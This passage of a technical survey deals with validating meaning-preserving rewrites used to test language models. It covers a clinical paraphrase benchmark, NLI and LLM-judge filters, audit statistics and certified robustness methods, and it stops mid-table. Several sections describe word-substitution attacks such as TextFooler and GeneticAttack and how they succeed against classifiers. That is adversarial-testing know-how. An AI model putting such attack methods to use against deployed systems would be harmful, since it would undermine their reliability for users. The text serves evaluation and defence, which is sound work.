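| Reinstatements by the clinician | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Final rejections | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Final set | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

The final set consists of the 1,753 rewrites that the judges accepted and the 8 that the clinician reinstated, so the clinician cannot have removed any that the judges had accepted. By the clinician's standard, the judges therefore caught all 15 invalid rewrites and wrongly flagged 8 valid ones.

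### How often the models changed their answers

Alkaeed and colleagues then tested 16 openly available language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each, on the final set. Their main measure, meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS), is the share of a question's rewrites on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. If $M(p)$ is the model's answer to question $p$ and $V(p)$ is the set of accepted rewrites, then

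$$\text{MVS}(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|} \sum_{p' \in V(p)} \mathbf{1}\left[M(p') \neq M(p)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Worst-case instability (WCI) concerns correctness. Let $s(q)$ be 1 if the model answers version $q$ correctly and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{WCI}(p) = \max_{q} s(q) - \min_{q} s(q),$$

where $q$ ranges over the original and all its accepted rewrites. The result is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and 1 if it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model that changes from one wrong answer to another on one of nine rewrites has an MVS of 0.11 and a WCI of 0. If it changes from the right answer to a wrong one, the MVS is the same but the WCI is 1.

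The average MVS across questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, and between 15% and 37% of questions had a WCI of 1. For example, LLaMA 3.1 8B changed its answer on an average of 7% of the rewrites of a DiagnosisQA question, but on 20% of the questions it answered some versions correctly and others incorrectly.

A low WCI can be misleading, because a model that is wrong whatever the wording counts as stable. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the lowest WCI on MedQA, at 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. The most accurate model, Qwen 3 8B Biomedical, answered 72% correctly and had the highest WCI, at 37%.

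Medical training made no consistent difference. In 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart, only one difference in MVS had a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. Compression mattered more in some cases. LLaMA 3.1 8B's WCI on DiagnosisQA was 20% when the model was compressed to four bits per parameter, as in the main experiments, and 12% at full precision.

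Reframing the question usually affected the models most, followed by putting clinical terms into everyday language. Adding or expanding abbreviations had less effect, but this result may understate the harm they cause. An NLI model that cannot interpret an abbreviation tends to reject its expansion, so rewrites with the most difficult abbreviations may never have reached the models under test.

The published counts also do not separate the rejected rewrites by type. If reframing a question changed its meaning more often than other edits did, and the reviewers missed some of those changes, part of reframing's larger effect would come from invalid rewrites.

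### The error rate among accepted rewrites

The clinician rejected 15 of the 1,776 rewrites that the NLI models had passed, or 0.84%. A common way to put a margin of error on such a small proportion is the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

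Here they are about 0.5% and 1.4%.

That calculation treats the 1,776 pairs as independent, but about nine of them come from each question, and a stem that is hard to rephrase one way is probably hard to rephrase in other ways. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 8.9$ and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size falls to about 690, and the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 1.9%.

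The judges may have wrongly flagged the 8 rewrites that the clinician reinstated, or the clinician may have overlooked real errors in them. With only one clinician, nobody can tell which. If all 8 were invalid, the rate would be 1.3%. Alkaeed and colleagues list the single reviewer as a limitation and plan to measure agreement between several. Disagreement is common even for everyday text. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of automatically generated paraphrases, two annotators often disagreed about synonym substitutions. They also agreed poorly about paraphrases in African American English, a dialect in which none of the annotators had formal expertise.

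The low error rate depends on where the rewrites came from. GPT-4o-mini had detailed instructions to keep the clinical facts, so it probably produced few errors for the filter to catch. The same three NLI models could let through a much larger share of invalid texts if the candidates were made by substituting neighbouring words from a list.

The choice of threshold also weakens the evidence slightly. Alkaeed and colleagues compared results at entailment thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90 with the judges' verdicts, and chose 0.85 because the number of accepted rewrites levelled off at about that point. Agreement between the NLI models and the judges at 0.85 therefore does not independently confirm that the threshold works, and the error rate on new questions might be somewhat higher.

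### The 224 rewrites that nobody checked

The 0.84% is the share of accepted rewrites that were invalid. To calculate the share of invalid rewrites that the filter accepted, we would also need to know how many of the 224 rewrites rejected by the NLI models were invalid, and Alkaeed and colleagues report no expert review of those. The table shows how much this second share could vary if the clinician's other verdicts were all correct.

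| Invalid rewrites among the 224 | Share of all invalid rewrites caught | Share of all valid rewrites lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 (0%) | 224 of 1,985 (11.3%) |
| 20 | 20 of 35 (57%) | 204 of 1,965 (10.4%) |
| 100 | 100 of 115 (87%) | 124 of 1,885 (6.6%) |
| 224 | 224 of 239 (94%) | 0 of 1,761 (0%) |

In the first row, the filter does nothing useful, because 0.75% of the 2,000 candidates would have been invalid before filtering, compared with 0.84% of those that passed. In the last row, the filter works extremely well. The published audit is consistent with both rows, but a review of 100 randomly chosen rejections would have ruled out at least one of them.

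The lost rewrites also affect the results for the 16 models. If most of the 224 were valid but unusually worded, the benchmark left out the rewrites most likely to confuse a model and so understates how unstable the models are. Some questions probably lost more rewrites than others. The WCI figures for DiagnosisQA are all multiples of 1/99, so one of its 100 questions seems to be missing, perhaps because none of its rewrites passed.

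### Why worst-case measures need cleaner data

Worst-case measures magnify a filter's errors, as the earlier example of a flawless model showed. With an error rate of 0.84% and an average of 8.9 accepted rewrites per question, the share of questions with at least one invalid rewrite would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0084)^{8.9} \approx 7\%$$

if the errors were independent. The exact figure cannot exceed 7.5%, because 15 invalid rewrites can belong to at most 15 of the 200 questions. It would be lower if several came from the same question. MVS is much less sensitive. Even if every invalid rewrite changed a model's answer, they would raise its average MVS by only about 0.01.

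These figures describe the data before the clinician removed the 15 rewrites. If the clinician had found only 80% of the invalid rewrites, about four would remain, affecting at most 2% of questions. Errors of that size could change the order of two closely matched models, but they could not account for most of the measured instability, since the models' WCI ranged from 15% to 37%. The conclusion that rewording changes these models' answers is therefore fairly secure, even though the filter's accuracy is unknown.

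### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

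| Pairs reviewed without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The limit assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(sn)$, so a reviewer who misses half the errors needs twice as many pairs to support the same claim.

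The judges caught all 15 invalid rewrites, but a judge that misses 18% of invalid rewrites would still catch 15 in a row about 5% of the time. So 15 cases are too few to justify replacing the clinician with the judges.

The rule also helps in planning an audit. If a tester has ten rewrites per question and wants at most 1% of questions to contain an invalid one, the error rate per rewrite can be at most about 0.1%. Showing this by sampling would take 3,000 pairs with no errors among them, more than the 2,000 candidates that Alkaeed and colleagues started with. For a benchmark of that size, it is easier to review every accepted rewrite, as they did.

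### Why an audit does not cover an attack

An audit estimates the error rate only for texts produced the same way as its sample. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about three of the roughly 3,000 candidates that GeneticAttack tries for each film review would be invalid. The earlier selection calculation showed that these invalid texts are the most likely to count as successes.

In practice the rate would not stay at 0.1%, because word substitution makes errors that a careful rewriting model seldom makes. We can learn little about how the filter handles these errors from an audit of GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, which contains few or no examples of the mistakes TextFooler's search would find.

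Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, ran TextFooler and three other attacks on four biomedical language models. Performance fell by an average of 21 percentage points under character edits and 18.9 under word edits. For TextBugger, one of these attacks, they took replacement words from the nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors trained on biomedical articles. Such vectors often place words with opposite meanings close together, so some of the 18.9 points may come from models responding correctly to text whose meaning had changed. An expert would have to review a sample of the successful attacks to find out how much.

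Invalid texts can do further harm if developers use them for training. Moradi and Samwald retrained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked texts, which improved robustness by an average of 11.3 points. If an edit turns "denies" into "reports" and the training example keeps its old label, the model learns to ignore the change. It would then look more robust on similar attacks but be worse at reading notes.

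### Earlier clinical tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for testing medical models on altered text, because a correct answer to an exam question does not show whether the model's explanation would hold up under a clinically equivalent rephrasing. Clinical benchmarks differ widely in how they check that a rephrasing is equivalent.

Moradi and colleagues relied on simple rules and the small user study described earlier. Participants in that study judged that 87% of the samples with milder edits kept their meaning and that 3%, or one sample out of 30, did not. The Wilson interval for that 3% runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the study cannot distinguish an error rate like the one Alkaeed and colleagues found from one 15 times higher.

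The same participants also judged 20 samples with riskier edits: deleted words, added or removed negations, changed word order and words replaced with supposed synonyms. By majority vote, only 30% kept their meaning, while 25% had a new meaning, 40% no longer made sense and 5% were ties. The negation edits were supposed to reverse the meaning, but other changes in meaning were unintentional. In two printed examples, a synonym edit replaces "tolerate procedure" with "tolerate therapy", and a deletion removes "acutely" from "acutely short of breath".

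Moradi and colleagues therefore checked the riskier edits by hand. They corrected the labels, discarded texts that no longer made sense, and stopped when they had 200 usable samples for each kind of edit and dataset. A similar study of general text, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), found nearly the same split. On average, its 20 participants judged that 94% of the milder edits kept their meaning and that 39% of the riskier ones were still meaningful and consistent with the label. The kind of edit matters far more than any of the thresholds discussed so far.

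In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students to make clinical decisions based on the texts, rather than judge whether two texts were equivalent. The dataset has 800 texts based on 200 cases. Llama 3 8B changed or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure, or added exclamations. GPT-4 turned other cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized those conversations. Three students read each text and decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed tests or other resources.

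In the pipeline Gourabathina and colleagues describe, these decisions are collected straight after the texts are rewritten. One of their examples changes the clinical content, although they state that the style changes leave it alone. A chemotherapy patient writes that she feels "really lightheaded" and almost passed out. In the uncertain version, she "might have almost passed out" and suggests that this is "possibly due to low blood pressure". An accurate entailment model would reject this rewrite because the original message does not mention blood pressure.

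The printed summary also changes the facts. The original case describes a 45-year-old man with a rash and does not mention allergies. The summary leaves out his age and adds that he has no known allergies. The model playing the patient invented that detail during the conversation, despite instructions to use only the information in the case.

Such changes make the results hard to interpret. When the students read summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated texts may have hidden or omitted relevant information. If so, the students were right to change their decisions, and the models failed to respond to the missing information.

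Changes in gender and style affected the students less than they affected the models. This is useful evidence that the changes preserved the labels, since readers who make the same decision about both versions have treated them as equivalent for that decision, even if some details differ.

The students also disagreed with one another, which adds noise to every comparison. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for the summaries. No student saw two versions of the same case, so every comparison between versions also compares different students. If 70% of students would answer "yes" to a text, two students picked at random would give different answers 42% of the time, even if the wording stayed the same. Having separate groups read identical texts would show how much of the measured change comes from this disagreement.

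### How reliable language-model judges are

Reports on language-model judges often give the percentage of cases in which the judge and a person agree. That percentage is misleading when nearly all the pairs are valid. In the Alkaeed study, the judges agreed with the clinician's verdict on 99.5% of rewrites, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed on 99.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

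$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For the judges and the clinician, $p_o$ is 0.9955 and $p_e$ is 0.9788, so kappa is about 0.79. For the judge that always answers "yes", kappa is 0. A kappa of 0.79 is good, but it depends on very few rejections. If the judges had missed 5 of the 15 invalid rewrites, raw agreement would still have been 99.3%, but kappa would have fallen to about 0.60.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to prompt wording, the judge found only 5 failures among 2,400 paraphrases. On a five-point scale of paraphrase quality, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human reference 83% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.45. When almost every paraphrase gets a high score, there is little variation for a correlation to measure. *Brittlebench* notes that this lack of variation also makes chance-corrected agreement unstable.

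Other checks suggest higher error rates than the clinician found. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) screened paraphrases of mathematics and general-knowledge questions with NLI models and language-model judges, then had five annotators review about 1,250 pairs. Agreement was above 92% on all four datasets and above 95% on three. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% for three of these datasets. Its pair counts match those in the first paper, so the two papers probably share one set of annotations and should not count as separate evidence.

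The annotators were reviewing paraphrases that the pipeline had kept, so each disagreement probably means that a person thought the meaning had changed. If so, 2% to 3% of the accepted paraphrases in those three datasets were invalid. If 3.1% of rewrites are invalid and each question has ten independent rewrites, 27% of questions would contain at least one invalid rewrite. *Same Question, Different Answers* also reports that its results held when it kept only the paraphrases that every judge accepted, with models such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 as judges. Requiring every judge to accept a paraphrase should reduce false accepts but increase false rejects, although judges from the same developer may share some errors.

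Judges do less well when the task requires finer distinctions. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges grouped the answers in each list of five by meaning and scored how consistent they were. Two experts did the same for 100 lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judges matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of lists and came within one point on 91%. That may be accurate enough for an average over many lists, but a filter has to make the right decision about each pair of texts.

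*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language-model judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when researchers rephrased their instructions. Human annotators rated the equivalence of the different versions at 76 out of 100 on average, which is high but leaves room for real differences that could justify some of the inconsistency. Even so, a tester who relies on one prompt, as Alkaeed and colleagues did, cannot tell how many verdicts would change under another.

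Validation on general text is also weak evidence that a judge will work on clinical text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested its judge on 1,379 pairs from a standard similarity benchmark. As with sentence encoders, a good result on such a benchmark does not show that a judge can tell a correct expansion of "MI" from an incorrect one.

In the most relevant comparison, *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) tested sentence encoders, NLI models and language-model judges on medical terms. They wanted to estimate how often two annotators agree when each describes a finding in their own words. In one experiment, they paired terms from three standard medical vocabularies, some of them synonyms and others naming different concepts. They then made the task harder by choosing non-synonyms that were closely related, more general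 or similarly spelled. The encoders' estimates became considerably worse, while those of the NLI models and judges mostly did not.

Wullschleger and colleagues recommend NLI models as a compromise, because language models were the most accurate but too slow for large numbers of comparisons. Their results on real annotations are less clear-cut. They got a probability from each judge in two ways, by reading it from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" and by asking the model to write it out. The table gives the average error in estimating agreement between annotators, as measured by Cohen's kappa. Lower errors are better.

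| Measure | Skin images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT encoder | 0.081 | 0.208 |
| PubMedBERT trained on MedNLI | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| General NLI model (mDeBERTa) | 0.072 | 0.282 |
| MedGemma 4B, internal scores | 0.005 | 0.258 |
| MedGemma 4B, written probability | 0.139 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, internal scores | 0.076 | 0.344 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, written probability | 0.076 | 0.061 |

The best method differed between the two datasets. With MedGemma, internal scores worked better for the skin images and written probabilities worked better for the X-rays. A tester therefore has to validate the whole procedure, including how the software reads the judge's answer, on the relevant kind of text. These experiments compared short descriptions instead of full notes and used small models with reasoning features switched off, so larger judges may do better.

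### Testing the reviewers with known errors

A tester can measure how often a judge or clinician misses errors by adding rewrites known to be wrong, without telling the reviewers. For example, the tester could add 100 rewrites with a reversed finding, a changed dose or a wrongly expanded abbreviation. If a reviewer catches all 100, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on their miss rate for errors of that kind. Adding 100 rewrites known to be correct would measure false rejects in the same way.

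The planted errors should include some that are hard to see, such as rewrite D of the running note. More reviewers would not help with that one, because they cannot tell from the two texts alone what the writer meant by "MI". The tester should either give reviewers the department and the rest of the record, or let them answer "cannot tell" and remove the pairs that get this answer from the benchmark.

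## What formal robustness certificates cover

An audit estimates how many altered texts are invalid, and a successful attack shows that a classifier fails on at least one text. Neither can show that no failure exists. A robustness certificate can, but only for a stated set of inputs. It is a proof that a classifier $f$ gives the same output for every text in a set $S(x)$ of altered versions of $x$:

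$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The proof concerns only $f$. Whoever defined $S(x)$ assumed that every text in it means the same as $x$, or at least has the same correct label. That definition takes the place of a meaning-preservation filter and can be wrong in the same ways.

The formula also leaves out correctness, since a classifier that mislabels $x$ can satisfy it by mislabelling everything else in the set too.

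### Lists of allowed words

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define $S(x)$ by listing the words allowed at each position, including the original word. Any combination of choices from these lists is in the set. They also require the classifier to give the correct label throughout, not just a constant one. Half of the film reviews they used have at least $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to test one by one, so they use a method called interval bound propagation:

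1. The software looks up the vector of every allowed word at each position.
2. For each coordinate, it records the smallest and largest values. These limits form a box that contains all the allowed vectors.
3. It works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could take for inputs in the box, then repeats this for each later layer.
4. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no combination of allowed words can change the output.

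A successful proof is conclusive, but a proof can fail even when no allowed word changes the output, because the box also contains points that don't correspond to any allowed word. Suppose two allowed words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier changes its output when the coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Both words give a sum of 1, so neither changes the output. But the box runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate and allows sums of up to 2, so the method can't certify the classifier.

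Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training classifiers to minimize the highest loss the bounds allow. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging substitutions a search could find.

| Training method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Entailment (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| Ordinary, with altered examples added | 35% | 71% |
| Minimising the worst-case bound | 75% | 75% |

The share of texts with a proof of correct classification cannot exceed these figures, because if a text has such a proof, no search can find an altered version that is misclassified.

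Jia and colleagues draw the allowed words from the same source as GeneticAttack, the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors, and use a language model to exclude nonsensical choices. They rely on an earlier finding that people gave texts altered this way the same label as the originals. But in Morris and colleagues' study, GeneticAttack's output scored poorly for preserving meaning. Jia and colleagues allow "best" to become "better", for example, which leaves a film review positive but weakens the praise. In an entailment task, such a change may also change the label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence entails another.

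### One wrong word in a list

With four allowed words at each of its six positions, the constructed sentence "Patient currently denies severe chest pain" gives a set of $4^6 = 4{,}096$ texts. If one of the four options for "denies" is "reports", a quarter of the set ($4^5 = 1{,}024$ texts) contains the wrong word, because the other five positions can still vary freely.

| Positions with one wrong option | Texts with at least one wrong word | Share of the set |
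|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,792 | 44% |
| 6 | 3,367 | 82% |

Longer texts have more positions where a substituted word can be wrong. A review with two options at each of 103 positions has about $10^{31}$ versions. If the alternative is wrong at ten of those positions, only one version in 1,024 has no wrong words.

Lists of allowed replacements are easy to inspect, however. In the six-word example, a reviewer has to check 18 replacements instead of 4,095 altered texts, as long as words that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. Inspection is harder for attacks such as GeneticAttack and TextFooler, which check each new replacement against text they have already altered. The set of texts they can reach therefore has no simple description, whereas a certificate requires the tester to fix the set in advance.

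### A limited number of edits

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines $S(x)$ as the set of all texts that can be made from $x$ by inserting, deleting or replacing at most $r$ words in total, where $r$ is called the certified radius. Its certificate covers insertions, unlike substitution-only certificates, which no longer apply if an attacker inserts a single word.

Randomised deletion makes many copies of the text and deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability $p$, between 80% and 95%. A classifier labels what remains of each copy, and the method returns the most common label.

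The certificate follows from comparing the votes for two texts that differ by $r$ edits. With probability at least $p^r$, the deletions remove every word involved in the edits, and the two texts leave identical remains. The edits can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. In the worst case the leading label loses that much and the runner-up gains as much, so the result is safe if

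$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \ge 2(1 - p^r),$$

where $\mu_1$ is a lower bound on the leader's share and $\mu_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. With $p = 0.9$, $\mu_1 = 0.95$ and $\mu_2 = 0.05$, the largest safe $r$ is 5. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6, so larger radii require deleting more words.

The guarantee is statistical because the vote shares are estimated from random copies. Huang and colleagues use 4,000 copies per certificate and a confidence level of 95%.

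| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, randomised deletion | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

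Accuracy falls most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not". But even a certificate with a radius of 1 covers every text made by inserting "not" somewhere in the input, and in a short clinical note that insertion can reverse the only relevant fact.

The running note, "Pt c/o CP, denies SOB. No hx of MI.", shows how poorly edit distance tracks meaning in terse text.

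| Rewrite | Word edits needed | Correct ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A: abbreviations expanded correctly | 11 | Accept |
| B: "denies SOB" becomes "reports SOB" | 1 | Reject |
| C: "No hx of MI" becomes "Hx of MI" | 1, ignoring capitals | Reject |
| D: "MI" expanded as "mitral insufficiency" | 2 | Reject |
| E: "CP" becomes "chest discomfort" | 2 | Depends on the standard |

A certificate with a radius of 2 covers rewrites B, C, D and E but not A, the only clearly faithful one. In a maintenance record, changing "serviceable" to "unserviceable" takes a single edit.

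The deletion method is also poorly suited to short texts. The note has nine words, so at a 90% deletion rate about 39% of the copies would be empty, and only 1% would keep both "Denies" and "SOB". Huang and colleagues did not test texts this short.

### Regions of an embedding space

A third approach defines $S(x)$ as a region of vectors around the original text's vector. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text to the nearest point where the classifier's output changes. Computing this radius exactly is impractical for real networks, so the paper computes lower and upper bounds instead. A proof that the output stays the same within some distance gives a lower bound, and finding a word substitution that changes the output gives an upper bound. In the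 paper's illustration, the classifier can safely treat "strange" and "odd" alike, but "timeless" falls between the two bounds, so the method guarantees nothing about it.

Text is discrete, so almost all the vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and a region, unlike a list of words, cannot be converted back into sentences to read. An encoder may also place sentences with different meanings in the same region. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions and the sentences they are supposed to represent.

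The shape of a region can affect whether it includes a paraphrase without also including a negation. In the three-dimensional example from the discussion of negation, the original was $T = (10, 0, 1)$, the paraphrase $P = (10, 3, 1)$ and the negation $N = (10, 0, -1)$. The negation is 2 units from the original and the paraphrase is 3 units away, so any ball around $T$ that reaches the paraphrase also contains the negation. The smallest box that contains $T$ and $P$ excludes the negation, because every point in that box has a third coordinate of 1.

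Casadio and colleagues build such boxes, which they call hyper-rectangles. They generate altered versions of a sentence, encode them, rotate the axes to fit the data more tightly, and take the smallest and largest value in each dimension. A box built this way is more selective than a ball, but it depends on every altered version being valid. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts a rewrite that also reverses the meaning, with the vector $(10, 3, -1)$. The third coordinate of the box now runs from −1 to 1, so the box contains $N$. A single false accept can therefore bring other invalid sentences into the box, including ones the filter never checked.

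### Certifying a detector of medical questions

Casadio and colleagues tested this approach on two tasks. One classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose that it is one. The other must recognise medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Both classifiers are small networks that take a sentence encoder's vector as input. The proofs cover these networks but not the encoder that maps each sentence to a vector.

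The table compares boxes built from altered sentences with fixed-size cubes around each original sentence, using two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the software can prove that the classifier gives the intended label throughout. Generalisability is the share of newly generated perturbations whose vectors fall inside the regions.

| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: verifiability | Robot questions: generalisability | Medical questions: verifiability | Medical questions: generalisability |
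|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have very high verifiability, but those for medical questions contain only 10 of 11,209 new perturbations. A tester who reported only the 97.86% verifiability would omit that the proofs, though valid, cover almost no other sentences.

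The generalisability figures in this table count all regions, including those without a proof. They also measure coverage of machine-made edits, mostly misspellings and single-word changes, so they do not show how many naturally worded questions would fall inside the regions.

The share of regions that can be proved safe depends on the proof software as well as the classifier. After Casadio and colleagues trained the medical classifier to resist changes within the boxes, three tools proved 57%, 82% and 88% of the same regions safe for the same network. As with interval bounds, an unproved region may still be safe.

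### What a loose similarity filter changed

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues added paraphrases written by Vicuna, a language model released in 2023, and checked whether the altered sentences were valid. Two annotators reviewed 290 pairs covering every kind of edit. The table shows their ratings of Vicuna's paraphrases.

| Vicuna's paraphrases | Label still correct, annotator 1 | Label still correct, annotator 2 | Exactly the same meaning, annotator 1 | Exactly the same meaning, annotator 2 |
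|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 78% | 70% | 54% | 76% |
| Medical questions | 88% | 74% | 46% | 50% |

For medical questions, the annotators were mostly unsure about the remaining labels rather than certain that they were wrong. They often disagreed about which labels still applied, with an agreement score of 0.29 out of 1. Some paraphrases added facts. For example, the paraphrase of a question about headaches from not eating enough added an explanation involving low blood sugar, much like the invented low blood pressure in Gourabathina and colleagues' data.

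Casadio and colleagues then discarded every altered sentence whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or lower. This is a very loose limit, since it allows an angle of up to 53°. With their smallest encoder, the filter kept the following shares:

| Kind of edit | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 87.84% | 96.12% |
| Word edits | 99.24% | 99.56% |
| Vicuna's paraphrases | 67.00% | 92.07% |

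The filter was stricter with misspellings than with word edits, even though misspellings usually keep the meaning and the word edits for the robot questions included added negations. Casadio and colleagues say they left negation out of the medical data because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" might need different labels, but a footnote still lists it among the medical edits. The medical results therefore provide little evidence about negation, the change that matters most in clinical text.

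They also measured the share of the original's words that each paraphrase kept, using the overlap score ROUGE-N. For medical questions, they report that the average score rose from 0.230 before filtering to 0.553 afterwards, and suggest that the filter removed paraphrases shorter than the originals. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the 92% of paraphrases that passed averaged 0.553, the average before filtering would be at least 0.51. The scores may come from different sets or different calculations, so they are weak evidence of what the filter removed.

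Casadio and colleagues then rebuilt the regions and retrained the classifiers without the discarded sentences. They also measured embedding error, the share of regions that contain a sentence from the wrong class. Generalisability varied with the classifier in these experiments, so the measure appears to count only regions with a proof.

| Measure | Robot, unfiltered | Robot, filtered | Medical, unfiltered | Medical, filtered |
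|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 15.92% | 21.89% | 70.61% | 73.47% |
| Generalisability | 19.00% | 21.65% | 70.05% | 70.60% |
| Regions with a wrong-class sentence | 1 of 3,400 | 3 of 3,400 | 0 of 989 | 0 of 989 |
| Wrong-class perturbations inside a region | 72 of 40,270 | 101 of 40,270 | 0 of 12,709 | 0 of 12,709 |

Filtering made more regions provable, but the number of faulty regions rose from one to three. That increase is too small to show that filtering made matters worse, and it may reflect the larger number of proofs. The embedding error of 0.09% understates the error rate among regions with a proof, because its denominator includes regions without one. Only about 744 of the 3,400 filtered regions had a proof. If all three faulty regions were among them, as the definition of the measure implies, the rate is about 0.4%.

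One sentence in a faulty region changes "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" to "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two questions as very similar in meaning, but the new one is no longer about the chatbot.

Casadio and colleagues found no errors in the medical data, but this is reassuring only for the task they set. Their wrong-class sentences were non-medical questions, which an encoder can easily separate from medical ones by topic. "I have chest pain" and "I don't have chest pain" would both count as medical, so the test could not detect a region that contained both.

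### When a constant output is the error

Suppose $S(x)$ contains both "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A classifier that detects medical text should give both the same label, but one that flags chest pain should give them different labels. If a certificate shows that the chest pain classifier's output is constant over $S(x)$, it therefore proves that the classifier mislabels at least one of the two texts.

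Training a model to get more certificates may therefore make it ignore important words, as retraining on mislabelled attacks can. In this failure, called excessive invariance, the output stays the same although the correct answer has changed. Ordinary robustness tests don't detect it, because they count every unchanged output as a success.

Randomised deletion makes excessive invariance hard to avoid. With a 90% deletion rate, replacing one word can change a label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. "Denies SOB" and "reports SOB" differ by one word but need different labels. If a two-class classifier gives the winning label for either text more than 60% of the votes, it will give the other text the same label, so one of the two will be wrong.

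La Malfa and colleagues proved that, for some film reviews, replacing any one word with any other, related or not, would leave the classifier's output unchanged, which would be alarming if the text were a terse clinical note.

A certificate can also cover unwanted insensitivity, where a model fails to respond to changes in the text that should matter. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues, who verified that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input. This rules out one sign that the model is ignoring the text, but a model could pass the check and still confuse "denies" with "reports".

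### The case against local robustness, and a reply

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this approach borrows too much from image classification. Besides the problem of vectors that match no text, they object that swapping words one for one misses most paraphrases. A proof for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but not "an enjoyable thriller". They add that antonyms can have similar vectors, so an allowed change may not preserve the label.

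To see whether certified training helps with language more generally, they trained small sentiment classifiers with interval bounds and tested them on sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. The table gives the average accuracy of 20 models on sentences built from templates. With two possible labels, guessing would score about 50%.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | Interval bounds, smaller region | Interval bounds, larger region |
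|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: negation | 40% | 39% | 42% |
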